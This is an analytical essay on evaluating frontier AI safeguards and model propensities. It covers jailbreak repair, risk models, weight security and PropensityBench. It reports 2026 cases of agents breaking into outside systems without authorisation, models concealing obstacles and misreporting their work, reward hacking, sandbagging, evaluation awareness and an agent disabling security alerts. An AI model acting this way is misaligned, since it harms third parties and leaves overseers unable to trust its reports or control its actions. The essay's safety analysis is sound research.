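If a company notices jailbreaks and fixes them quickly, an attacker may have to do much more work to complete a long project. For example, if a project takes 12 weeks and the company closes each jailbreak three weeks after the attacker starts using it, the attacker needs four jailbreaks in a row. If each takes 100 hours to find, the attacker spends 400 hours finding them. Halving the repair time would double that to 800.

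When it launched Opus 4, Anthropic aimed to strengthen its classifiers within "days to weeks" of discovering a jailbreak. To do this, it has a language model write many variations of the attack, then trains a classifier to block them. Anthropic found that this greatly reduces the success of similar attacks and, to a lesser degree, of different ones. The company also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, watches forums and black markets, and runs slower monitors that can catch what the real-time classifiers miss.

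The target of days to weeks is a plan, though, not a record of how long repairs have taken. Nikki Teran, a biosecurity specialist at the non-profit NTI, praised OpenAI's similar system in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. But she thought perhaps the most critical open question was how quickly and effectively the company could detect and stop real attackers.

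Verified access is meant to reduce the harm that strict filters do to legitimate research. OpenAI planned to give vetted customers detailed answers about dual-use biology (work that can help or harm) while still blocking requests about weapons. Anthropic exempts some organisations from certain classifier blocks after checking their legitimacy, basic security and history of following its rules, and it continues to monitor them.

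Neither company's launch report includes an error rate for this vetting. Such a rate would be hard to measure, as the September cases show. A working scientist at a real institution could pass many of the obvious checks, and Anthropic couldn't determine what the users in those cases intended even after investigating them.

Restricting access also provides less protection if people can get the same capability elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that in October 2026 the institute tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such a tool will provide less protection than the company expects.

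### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Even a well-run red-team exercise gives a developer a number of hours but no obvious way to decide whether it is enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* proposes a five-step plan. The developer first states which attackers and harms its safeguards must stop, then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why all this is sufficient.

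*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical company's plan for testing the safeguards on a model known to be dangerous without them. The company hires red teamers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. For each red teamer, it plots the number of requests answered against the time spent getting past the safeguards. The company doesn't ban these testers, because that would interrupt the exercise. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the company adds that time to the results.

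The next step is to work out how much the safeguards would delay a real attacker. Let r be the number of harmful requests answered, Q the number an attacker would make per day with an unprotected model, and E(r) the extra time that the safeguards add. The chance of success that an attacker would have reached after r/Q days now takes

r/Q + E(r) days.

The company combines this delay with experts' estimates of how long attackers would keep trying. The expected harm per year is

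a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how attempts are distributed by the time attackers invest.

As an invented example, suppose there are 10 attempted attacks a year, each needing 100 requests at one per day. Attackers who finish their requests have a 10% chance of success, and those who give up early have none. If 40% of attackers would keep going for 100 days, an unprotected model leads to 10 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4 successful attacks a year. If the red team shows that the safeguards add 200 days, and only 5% of attackers would keep going for 300, the number falls to 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05. If 0.02 attacks a year would succeed without the model, the protected model adds 0.03 a year, compared with 0.38 for the unprotected one.

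The red team measured only the 200 days. Experts estimated the share of attackers who would persist, and if that share were 20% instead of 5%, the protected model would lead to four times as many successful attacks. The calculation is useful because it makes such guesses visible, but it can't make them accurate. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and recommend cautious estimates.

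A public universal jailbreak would remove most of the delay. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the company keep testing after release and fix the problem within a month, restricting access to the model if necessary. In their simulation, risk takes about three months to exceed the limit after the safeguards fail completely, because each attack takes a long time. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, and the method wouldn't suit a harm that someone could cause with only a few answers or within a few days.

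The argument also requires that red teamers are on average better than novice attackers, that attackers make the same requests they would make to an unprotected model, and that the company keeps its safeguards running. Red teaming a working filter can't test the last condition, and it would not have revealed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers.

### Weight security

Classifiers and account bans work only while the model runs on the company's own computers. A thief who copies the model's weights avoids both, and can remove the model's refusals with further training. The company can't patch a stolen copy or get it back.

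There is much less evidence on protection against theft than on jailbreaks. OpenAI lists access controls, stronger infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and dedicated security teams, but its report on ChatGPT agent gives no test results for any of them. Anthropic describes its measures in more detail. For example, two people must authorise certain actions, and the company controls which software can run on employees' devices. Its stated aim is to protect against non-state attackers, so even complete success would not cover states, the most capable thieves.

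Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems, and it might be possible to measure how much protection this gives. If a model's weights took up 2 terabytes and a thief could send out only 1 megabyte per second without attracting attention, the theft would take about 23 days. Testers could compare that with the time security staff need to notice a suspicious transfer. But the limit would not stop someone who took the data out by another route.

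The security of model weights is harder to test than a chatbot's filters. Red teamers can send a chatbot hundreds of thousands of harmless test attacks and count the successes. A test break-in at a company involves its staff, buildings, suppliers and computers, and testers can repeat it far less often. Publishing the details could help real thieves. A company also may not know if someone has already stolen its weights.

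One possible backup is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a stolen model contains less dangerous knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute tested this in 2026 on open-weight models that work with proteins and found the filtering effective and selective. However, its effects did not necessarily survive further training, which a thief could also do.

In the invented example, the protected model led to 0.05 successful attacks a year and the unprotected one to 0.4. Suppose there is a 10% chance that thieves have already stolen the weights and made them available to the same attackers. The expected number of successful attacks a year is then 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.085. Better classifiers could reduce the first term but not the 0.04 from stolen weights, which is almost half the total.

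## What do propensity tests add, and can their results be trusted?

Someone who sets out to make a biological weapon already intends harm and decides what to ask the model for, so the model's own tendencies matter mainly in whether it agrees to help. Tests of refusals and classifiers already measure that. The 2025 declarations all concerned this kind of misuse. On their own, they support moving effort from capability tests to safeguard tests, but they give little reason to study what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful.

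The case for propensity tests also assumes that models are now capable enough to cause serious harm by their own actions while doing legitimate work. In the payment example, the model's habits matter if an honest company gives it the job but not if a thief controls the account.

### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark on its agents, models that use tools to work through long tasks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that hundreds of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without authorisation. METR, which investigated independently, put the number at about 700 of some 1,200 agents and thought their main motive was to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked. The agents broke into another company even though this aim was narrow.

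Investigators later found similar unauthorised access to United Nations and Australian government systems. On September 20 an agent in training, which OpenAI had meant to keep offline, reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had further precautions in place.

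The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of its own tests. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, or 8%. With so few runs, the true share of runs with such actions could be between about 4% and 15%.

This record supports the premise for computer security. The July agents were skilled enough to break into a real company. According to Mint, OpenAI had also concluded by early September that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on secure systems without step-by-step human help.

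The record includes no comparable incidents in biology. The incidents all took place on computers, whereas a model acting alone would need a laboratory, or people to work in one, to make a pathogen. The damage also fell far short of a catastrophe.

The agents' task matters too. The July agents were working on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the job is to break into systems, but they chose the wrong target. An agent that settles invoices may behave quite differently, so a company that wants to use one should test it on invoices.

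### PropensityBench

A capability score might be a rough guide to propensity if more capable models reliably behaved better, or reliably behaved worse, than weaker ones. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested whether capability and propensity are correlated by giving 12 models simulated jobs in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which covers behaviour such as a model copying itself or acquiring resources.

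Each scenario gives the model a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one forbidden. The instructions name the forbidden tool and explain what harm it would do. The safe tool then fails every time, with a message attributing the failure to the system behind the tool and not to the way the model used it. The model can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool, which needs no inputs and therefore no skill. All the dangerous abilities are simulated, so a model can choose one it doesn't have.

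Sehwag and colleagues then added pressure by following the opening round with up to 12 messages, each more urgent than the last and many from more senior people. They used six kinds of pressure, including a shrinking deadline, financial losses and threats to replace the model. Combining these with 979 scenarios gives the benchmark 5,874 tasks. A model's score is the share of tasks in which it used the forbidden tool at least once.

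| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

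The most worrying results are in the last column, where Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a bland name but left its function and the written warnings unchanged. The new name almost quadrupled o4-mini's rate. Some models seem to react more to alarming words than to the consequences the instructions describe. Asking the models about their intentions wouldn't have revealed this, because more than 99% of the time they said the forbidden tool was off limits.

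The rise from the first column to the second is harder to interpret, because pressure also gave the models more chances. Without pressure, a model had a single round of up to 12 turns. With full pressure it had up to 13 rounds, and one use of the forbidden tool in any of them counted. If o3 had an independent 2.2% chance of using the tool in each round, repetition alone would give a score of

1 − 0.978¹³ ≈ 25%,

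which is more than the 10.5% it actually scored. The rounds aren't really independent, so this overstates the effect of repetition, but for o3 the comparison can't show that pressure did anything. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the same sum gives 39%, only half of the measured 77.8%, so there the messages very probably mattered.

Models that used the forbidden tool also did so early, at about level 2.5 of 12 on average, when the messages were still mild. Repeated failures of the safe tool may be most of the pressure a model needs to use the forbidden one.

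Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is "largely decoupled" from propensity. They compared each model's propensity score with its rating on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and found a correlation of about 0.10. Their text and chart caption are inconsistent about whether the more capable models behaved slightly better or slightly worse. The inconsistency hardly matters, because with only 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.6.

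The differences between individual models are better evidence. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both flagship models in mid-2025, but under full pressure o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%. Nobody could have predicted that gap from their capability scores. This is enough to support propensity tests, because the argument for them requires only that capability scores can't replace them.

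The scores also varied by field. Claude Sonnet 4 used the forbidden tool in 3.7% of biology tasks and 21.2% of self-proliferation tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in 65.5% and 90.5%. A developer that tested behaviour only in biology, the field that got most of the attention in work on capability thresholds, would have underestimated how readily both models use the forbidden tool.

These percentages are not estimates of how often a model would do harm at work, because real tools rarely fail on every attempt while increasingly senior people demand a result and a forbidden alternative is available. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models and for showing which details of a situation change their behaviour.

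### Two tests of GPT-6 Astra

Comparisons can also go wrong. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model and reported that it was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

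Later in September the UK AI Security Institute published a contrary result. It had looked for simulated supply-chain attacks that nobody had requested. Such attacks reach a target through software or services that the target relies on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, so the figures describe the model rather than the protected product.

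A different model looked safer on each test, and anyone who had seen only one test would have been confident in its result.

Skill may explain part of the difference. The institute's figures count completed attacks, and completing an attack takes both an attempt and the ability to finish it. If Astra completed every attack it started, Sol could have started just as many and completed only about a fifth. In that case the two models would have the same propensity, and Astra would be better at hacking. The harm to victims would be the same either way, but the developer would have a different problem to fix.

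OpenAI's test may also have been too similar to a failure the company already knew about. After a bad incident, a developer will try to train the behaviour away, and a test modelled on the incident can then show success on just the behaviour the training targeted. On September 9, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain which of its tests it had built after training, and how this one related to the training and the incident. The revision adds that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

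Rates of cheating depend on the test in much the same way. This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, means exploiting gaps in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that in 25 scenarios run by the testing company Gray Swan, rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the same model cheated in about 30% of cases on another benchmark, which it describes as still in progress, so a developer who quoted either number as the model's overall rate of cheating would mislead people.

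### The model that OpenAI held back

On September 28 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work to users.

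Another biology test could no longer change this kind of decision. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra after placing it at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. It held back the successor because of how the successor behaved. A propensity result therefore met the value-of-information standard in practice, by changing a release decision about a flagship product.

Other pressures probably influenced the decision too. At the time, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models, faced a lawsuit from Florida's attorney general and was days away from a Senate hearing on rogue agents. Under less pressure, the same scores might have led to a delay or a warning label. Press accounts of Jain's remarks also contain no rates, so outsiders can't tell how far below the bar the model fell, or whether the bar would have stopped earlier models.

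Jain also described a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the habit of giving up when a task gets difficult, but training a model to persist can also make it continue when it should stop and ask. A developer that measures only one of these habits may make the other worse. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* models propensities as two-sided, which fits this case well.

Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI would keep the shelved model's base and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. On October 26, OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, with sections on whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. The next Astra model released was GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new frontier model for the hardest projects. This model may descend from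 the shelved base.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, has a section on "blocker deception", in which a model conceals or misrepresents the obstacles that stopped it from finishing a task. The results were mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card as reporting that the models left known obstacles out of their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. That is worryingly similar to one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra on this point, and better on scope, but shelving the earlier model evidently did not commit OpenAI to releasing only models that improve on every measure of honesty.

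### What a clean result can rule out

A bad result stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers more often want to use good results as evidence that a model is safe to release, but good results prove little about rare behaviour.

Suppose testers run a model 3,000 times and never see a bad act. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean set is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

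p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1%. A higher rate would have shown up at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound. As a shortcut, the bound after n clean runs is about 3/n.

At a million sessions a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 bad acts a day. The real number may be zero, but 3,000 clean runs can't show that. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 sessions would do so about 100 times a day, yet it would have a 74% chance of completing all 3,000 runs without a bad act. Testers would need about 3 million clean runs to show that the model would misbehave less than once a day.

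A propensity bound means little without a safeguard test, because whether 1,000 acts a day is tolerable depends on what the acts are, how many the safeguards stop, and whether the rest can be reversed. If the acts are unapproved payments and the company's controls stop 98% of them, about 20 a day get through, and the company can probably reverse those. Twenty attacks a day on other companies' computers would be intolerable.

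The bound also assumes that the runs are independent, but they rarely are. Testers often write a limited number of scenarios and repeat each one. If the 3,000 runs are 100 scenarios repeated 30 times each, and the model's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, the testers have only 100 independent observations. Their upper bound is then about 3%, or up to 30,000 bad acts a day.

Unsanctioned actions can cluster within single runs. The 19 in the institute's 122 runs occurred in only 10 runs, but if they had been spread randomly, they would have occurred in about 18. An agent that has taken one unsanctioned action seems more likely to take another in the same run, so treating the 19 actions as independent observations would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

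Testers who can't run a model millions of times can target their search for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents, models with a large computing budget that search for situations in which another model misbehaves. They change the task, watch the response and adapt the next attempt. These searches have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, and models that made up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns such findings into fixed tests to compare later models and check whether its safeguards would catch the behaviour.

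A search of this kind shows that a failure is possible but provides almost no evidence of how common it is. An auditor that finds a bad act on its 50,000th attempt has steered towards it throughout the search, so the failure might never occur in ordinary use, or it might occur once a day.

### When a model recognises the test

Even 3 million clean runs would prove little if the model behaved differently because it was being tested. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is one form of what OpenAI calls "metagaming", which is reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the situation the model has been given.

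Evaluation awareness can increase during training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI measured it over an experimental training run and found that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also persists in newer models. Mowshowitz quotes the GPT-6.2 card as reporting more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra showed.

Taken at face value, a recognition rate of 20.6% would weaken the statistics only a little. If a model recognised that share of the 3,000 clean runs as tests and always behaved well in them, the other 2,382 runs would still count, and the upper bound would rise from 0.1% to about 0.13%. If it recognised 90% of the runs, only 300 would count and the bound would be 1%, or 10,000 bad acts a day. If it recognised all of them, there would be no upper bound.

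The measured rate is probably too low, though, because researchers usually detect awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down. OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay legible in written reasoning as training continues, so a falling rate could mean that awareness has become rarer or only harder to see. The runs in which a model recognises the test may also be the ones that matter most, because scenarios with strong temptation tend to look like tests.

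*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI, on long tasks where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six handled these situations worse in the tests than in comparable real ones, contrary to the usual assumption that models behave better when they recognise a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

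They then ran an experiment in which telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring had a large effect. The direction of that effect depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. This would make sense if models try to satisfy the test they think they are taking. A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would have heeded in real use.

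Results like these also cast doubt on bad scores. If a model fails a safety test because it misread the test's purpose, the developer may hold back or retrain a model that would have behaved well. That mistake is much less harmful than releasing a dangerous model, but it isn't harmless, and retraining in response to a misreading could introduce new faults.

A small experiment from November found the more familiar effect, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. peralice gave models a honeypot task, which offers a tempting way to cheat, and added an opening line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only slightly, from 57% to 53%.

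These findings, which peralice calls very tentative, come from a couple of days' work on one environment, chosen because it had looked promising in an earlier version of the experiment. They conflict less with OpenAI's experiment than they first appear to. The added line revealed both that this was a test and that the test was about behaviour, and OpenAI's results changed because a purpose was stated.

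A developer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a safety margin. The tests made OpenAI's six models look worse than they were in use, while Fable 5.2 could look almost five times better when it recognised a test. The size and direction of the error depend on the model and on what it infers the test is about, and both can change with the next release.

Comparisons between models may be more reliable than the measured rates themselves. In OpenAI's study, models that scored higher in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests still helped show which model was more careful. But that finding covers only one kind of decision at one company, and the opposite verdicts on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol show that it guarantees little when tests look for different things.

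### Better tests, model internals and real use

One way to address this is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes the personal details and has different models continue from the same point. For agents, another model simulates the tools, using a snapshot of the files and a record of the tools' original outputs. This gives every model the same realistic work, and testers don't have to invent obvious temptations.

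An inconsistent reply from a simulated tool can still reveal that the setting is an imitation. A setting that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so testers have to keep improving it. The most convincing test of an agent would use real systems and a real internet connection, but as the July incident showed, a failed test can then hurt people who never agreed to take part.

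Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, might reveal when a model recognizes a test without saying so in its written reasoning. If researchers can find an internal signal that rises when the model treats a situation as a test, they can look for it in runs where the written reasoning doesn't mention testing. They can also suppress the signal and repeat the test. If the model then misbehaves more often, recognizing the test had improved its original score.

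If a model behaves the same after researchers suppress signs that it knows it is being tested, the result is ambiguous. Awareness may have made no difference, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong signal or only one of several. Testers face the same ambiguity when they fail to draw out a capability. For now, researchers can use interpretability to cast doubt on a clean result more easily than to confirm one.

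Records of real use avoid the recognition problem almost entirely, and they cover enough sessions to reveal rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 sessions and handles a million sessions a day, a monitor that catches half the cases will find about 50 a day. Real use also produces failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI describes an agent that switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it applied the instruction to the alerts too. A test built around temptation would probably have missed this misreading.

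The records also have limits. Monitors miss some bad acts, and when a safeguard blocks an action, no one can see what the model would have done next. Users and tasks change from month to month, which makes models hard to compare. Much of OpenAI's evidence comes from its own researchers, whose work isn't typical of what customers do.

The biggest drawback is that the model has to be in use first. A limited release can reduce the risk. Suppose a company allows 10,000 sessions a day for 30 days and its monitor detects no bad acts. If the monitor never misses, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3 in 300,000, or 10 bad acts a day at full scale. The bound after the 3,000 laboratory runs was 1,000 a day. If the monitor catches only half the cases, the bound doubles to 20 a day, so the company also has to test the monitor by planting known bad acts and counting how many it detects.

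That approach suits faults the company can correct after seeing them a few times, such as an agent leaving an obstacle out of its report, but not an attack on somebody else's computers. Pre-release evidence about such attacks still has to come from sealed tests and auditor agents, where the model may detect that it is being watched.

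## Where do capability tests still decide something?

Capability results can be essential to some decisions about a model even when they are useless for others. Anthropic no longer needs a test to decide whether its best models get protections against novices who want to make known weapons, but it still has to judge whether those models could help specialists make new ones. OpenAI faced a similar question about cyberattacks in August 2026, and the answer changed how it handled its next flagship model. When a company is about to publish a model's weights, a capability result may decide whether it releases them at all.

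### Help with weapons nobody has made before

Anthropic revised CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, in its August 2026 Risk Report. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes the earlier definition as simpler. The new one depends only on whether a model can "substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such a weapon requires.

The revision changes which test would determine whether a model has reached the threshold. Suppose a team of ten experienced virologists uses a model to halve the time it spends reading and planning, while another team uses the model in place of a virologist it lacks. The model helps both teams a lot, but only the second case is evidence of a CB-2 capability. Researchers could test for this capability by giving a difficult, harmless project to teams that lack a key specialist and letting some consult the model and others a real specialist.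 The more obvious trial, which times complete expert teams with and without the model, might find a large gain even if the model is below the threshold.

The definition makes sense if the obstacle to weapons programmes is a shortage of rare skills. If the obstacle is time or money, a model could add a lot of risk without reaching CB-2. Anthropic came close to describing such a model in June. It wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it still placed the model below CB-2.

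In August Anthropic did not go as far as saying that its models could replace the scarce expertise, according to a summary on the brokerage site Webull. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, but with substantial uncertainty. The news site gentic.news argues that judgements like this are biased towards finding that a threshold has not been crossed. That is plausible, because evidence that a model has the capability would have to come from expert projects that researchers can rarely run, so they would lack this evidence even if the model had it.

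The bias did limited damage in the case of Mythos 5, because Anthropic added protections against both novel and known weapons even though it concluded that the model had crossed only the lower threshold. So the CB-2 finding affects what Anthropic has to show about those protections, but it didn't decide whether the model got them. A safety case for a model past CB-2 would have to cover state laboratories, whose experts may get around filters that stop an undergraduate, and state spies, who may get through security designed against criminals.

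More depends on OpenAI's equivalent, because if a model reaches Critical in biology, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In November OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol were still at High. Mowshowitz reads the system card as showing slightly lower scores than before on the tests for High and slightly higher scores on the tests for Critical. He also quotes OpenAI as "beginning to prepare" for a model at Critical by developing four representative scenarios to analyze in detail.

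Some of the evidence for staying at High came from two leading experts in pandemic science. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of the exercise. The experts tried to get sensitive, non-public information about existing and new threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without guardrails. They kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate someone without specialised knowledge looking for dangerous ideas. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios.

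That is reassuring about a poorly informed adversary. But one of the two routes to Critical involves an expert using the model to develop a new threat, and the exercise provides little evidence about that attacker because an expert would not stick to minimal prompts. A second round in which the same experts steered the model as hard as they could would be more relevant, although the results would be more dangerous to write down.

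Mowshowitz suspects that Astra recognised the biology tests and did worse on them than it could have, which evaluators call sandbagging. He notes that its scores stayed flat while it improved elsewhere, and that outside tests showed possible signs of sandbagging. He still doubts that the GPT-6.2 models belong at Critical, but he isn't confident. If he is right about the sandbagging, OpenAI's decision rests on a negative result that understates what Astra can do.

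Ordinary refusals could also explain low scores, and one OpenAI release shows how large their effect can be. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that OpenAI launched on October 30. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and differs only in what it will answer and who may use it. The two models scored very differently on a test of hazardous biological knowledge.

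| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score, with refusals counted as wrong | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Score divided by the share of questions answered | About 89% | About 86% |

The last row is rough, because each score uses the model's most common answer over 32 attempts. But it suggests that refusals account for the whole 15-point gap. As a measure of what Astra knows, 63.3% is much too low.

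OpenAI corrects for refusals by counting each one as a correct answer. This raises GPT-Rosalind-6's score to 85.0%, above the 80% threshold that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. The correction doesn't account for a model that answers but holds something back, so it doesn't rule out Mowshowitz's suspicion.

### New biology tests with no line to cross

After the correction, GPT-Rosalind-6 was above the High threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept it at High, as expected for a model with Astra's weights. Tests of this kind no longer decide the classification, and OpenAI has started building others that cover expert work.

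Bio-Probe gives a model the context of an experiment and a hypothesis, and the model estimates the probability that the results will support it. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who ran the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared the results publicly, so the model can't have read the answers. Choosing which experiments are worth running is a large part of a senior scientist's expertise, so the test is relevant to novel weapons.

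The sample is also very small, at 21 results. Suppose each result is one yes-or-no prediction and a model gets 15 right. Its true success rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 89%, and coin tosses would do at least as well about 4% of the time. A developer could not responsibly halt or clear a training programme on that evidence.

In a second test, EUREKA-Bench, a model has to invent and program new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as how stable a protein is or which bacteria a virus can infect. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy on hidden data and grades its novelty separately. The separate grade is useful because a model can score well on accuracy by applying a standard method competently. OpenAI cares about novelty because scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate.

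For the third, a company called Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra, in simulation, to change the DNA of three harmless organisms that stand in for dangerous ones, then design a two-stage assessment to check the results. The work would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from its own mistakes and interpret the data, with no human steering once a run had started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility.

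None of these tests informs a threshold decision yet. OpenAI calls the first two exploratory and internal, and wrote of the third that it has no "indicative threshold for what would constitute concerning uplift". The lack of a threshold matters most for the laboratory test, because running the whole cycle without a human is the other route to Critical in biology. According to Mowshowitz, Sequitur found large improvements where OpenAI's own tests found little change. OpenAI therefore had no agreed way to act on its most striking result, which came from the test closest to the definition of Critical.

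OpenAI could fix this by deciding, before it tests the next model, which result would lead it to treat that model as Critical. A threshold based on a simulated test would be crude, because simulations leave out handling errors and any biological behavior their programmers didn't expect. It could still act as an early warning that triggers a slower trial with real equipment.

Evidence can also come from research unrelated to thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models can design new proteins using only reasoning and general programming tools. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of attaching to five targets, though specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates. An internal research model matched or beat specialised models on many design tasks.

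A protein that attaches to a target is far from being a weapon. But OpenAI also notes that using and coordinating the specialised models takes substantial expertise, and a general model that people can direct in plain language replaces some of it. This is close to what CB-2 now covers. The experts' judgment that ideation was weak is compatible with the protein results, because coming up with a dangerous idea and carrying out a design that someone else has specified are different skills. A developer that assessed only ideation would have an incomplete picture of how its model could help a capable team.

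### From High to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. If it had then applied the argument from biology too broadly and stopped testing cyber capability, it would have missed a change that took about seven months.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and build, without human help, working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws the software's makers don't know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

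OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below this level because it could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not put together complete attacks on its own. In early August, after a few days of internal tests on Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI made the critical designation official on September 1, based on automated benchmarks and expert assessments.

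In this case, a capability result met the value-of-information standard. It came before the release, differed from the previous flagship's result, and changed both what OpenAI's staff could do with the model and what customers would get. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, regardless of release plans, so testing only at launch would have been too late.

Because of the designation, OpenAI also offers ordinary buyers a model that refuses the most dangerous requests and approved security teams one that refuses less. At launch, OpenAI planned to limit the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with reduced cybersecurity refusals to a smaller, separately approved group under a programme called Daybreak Red.

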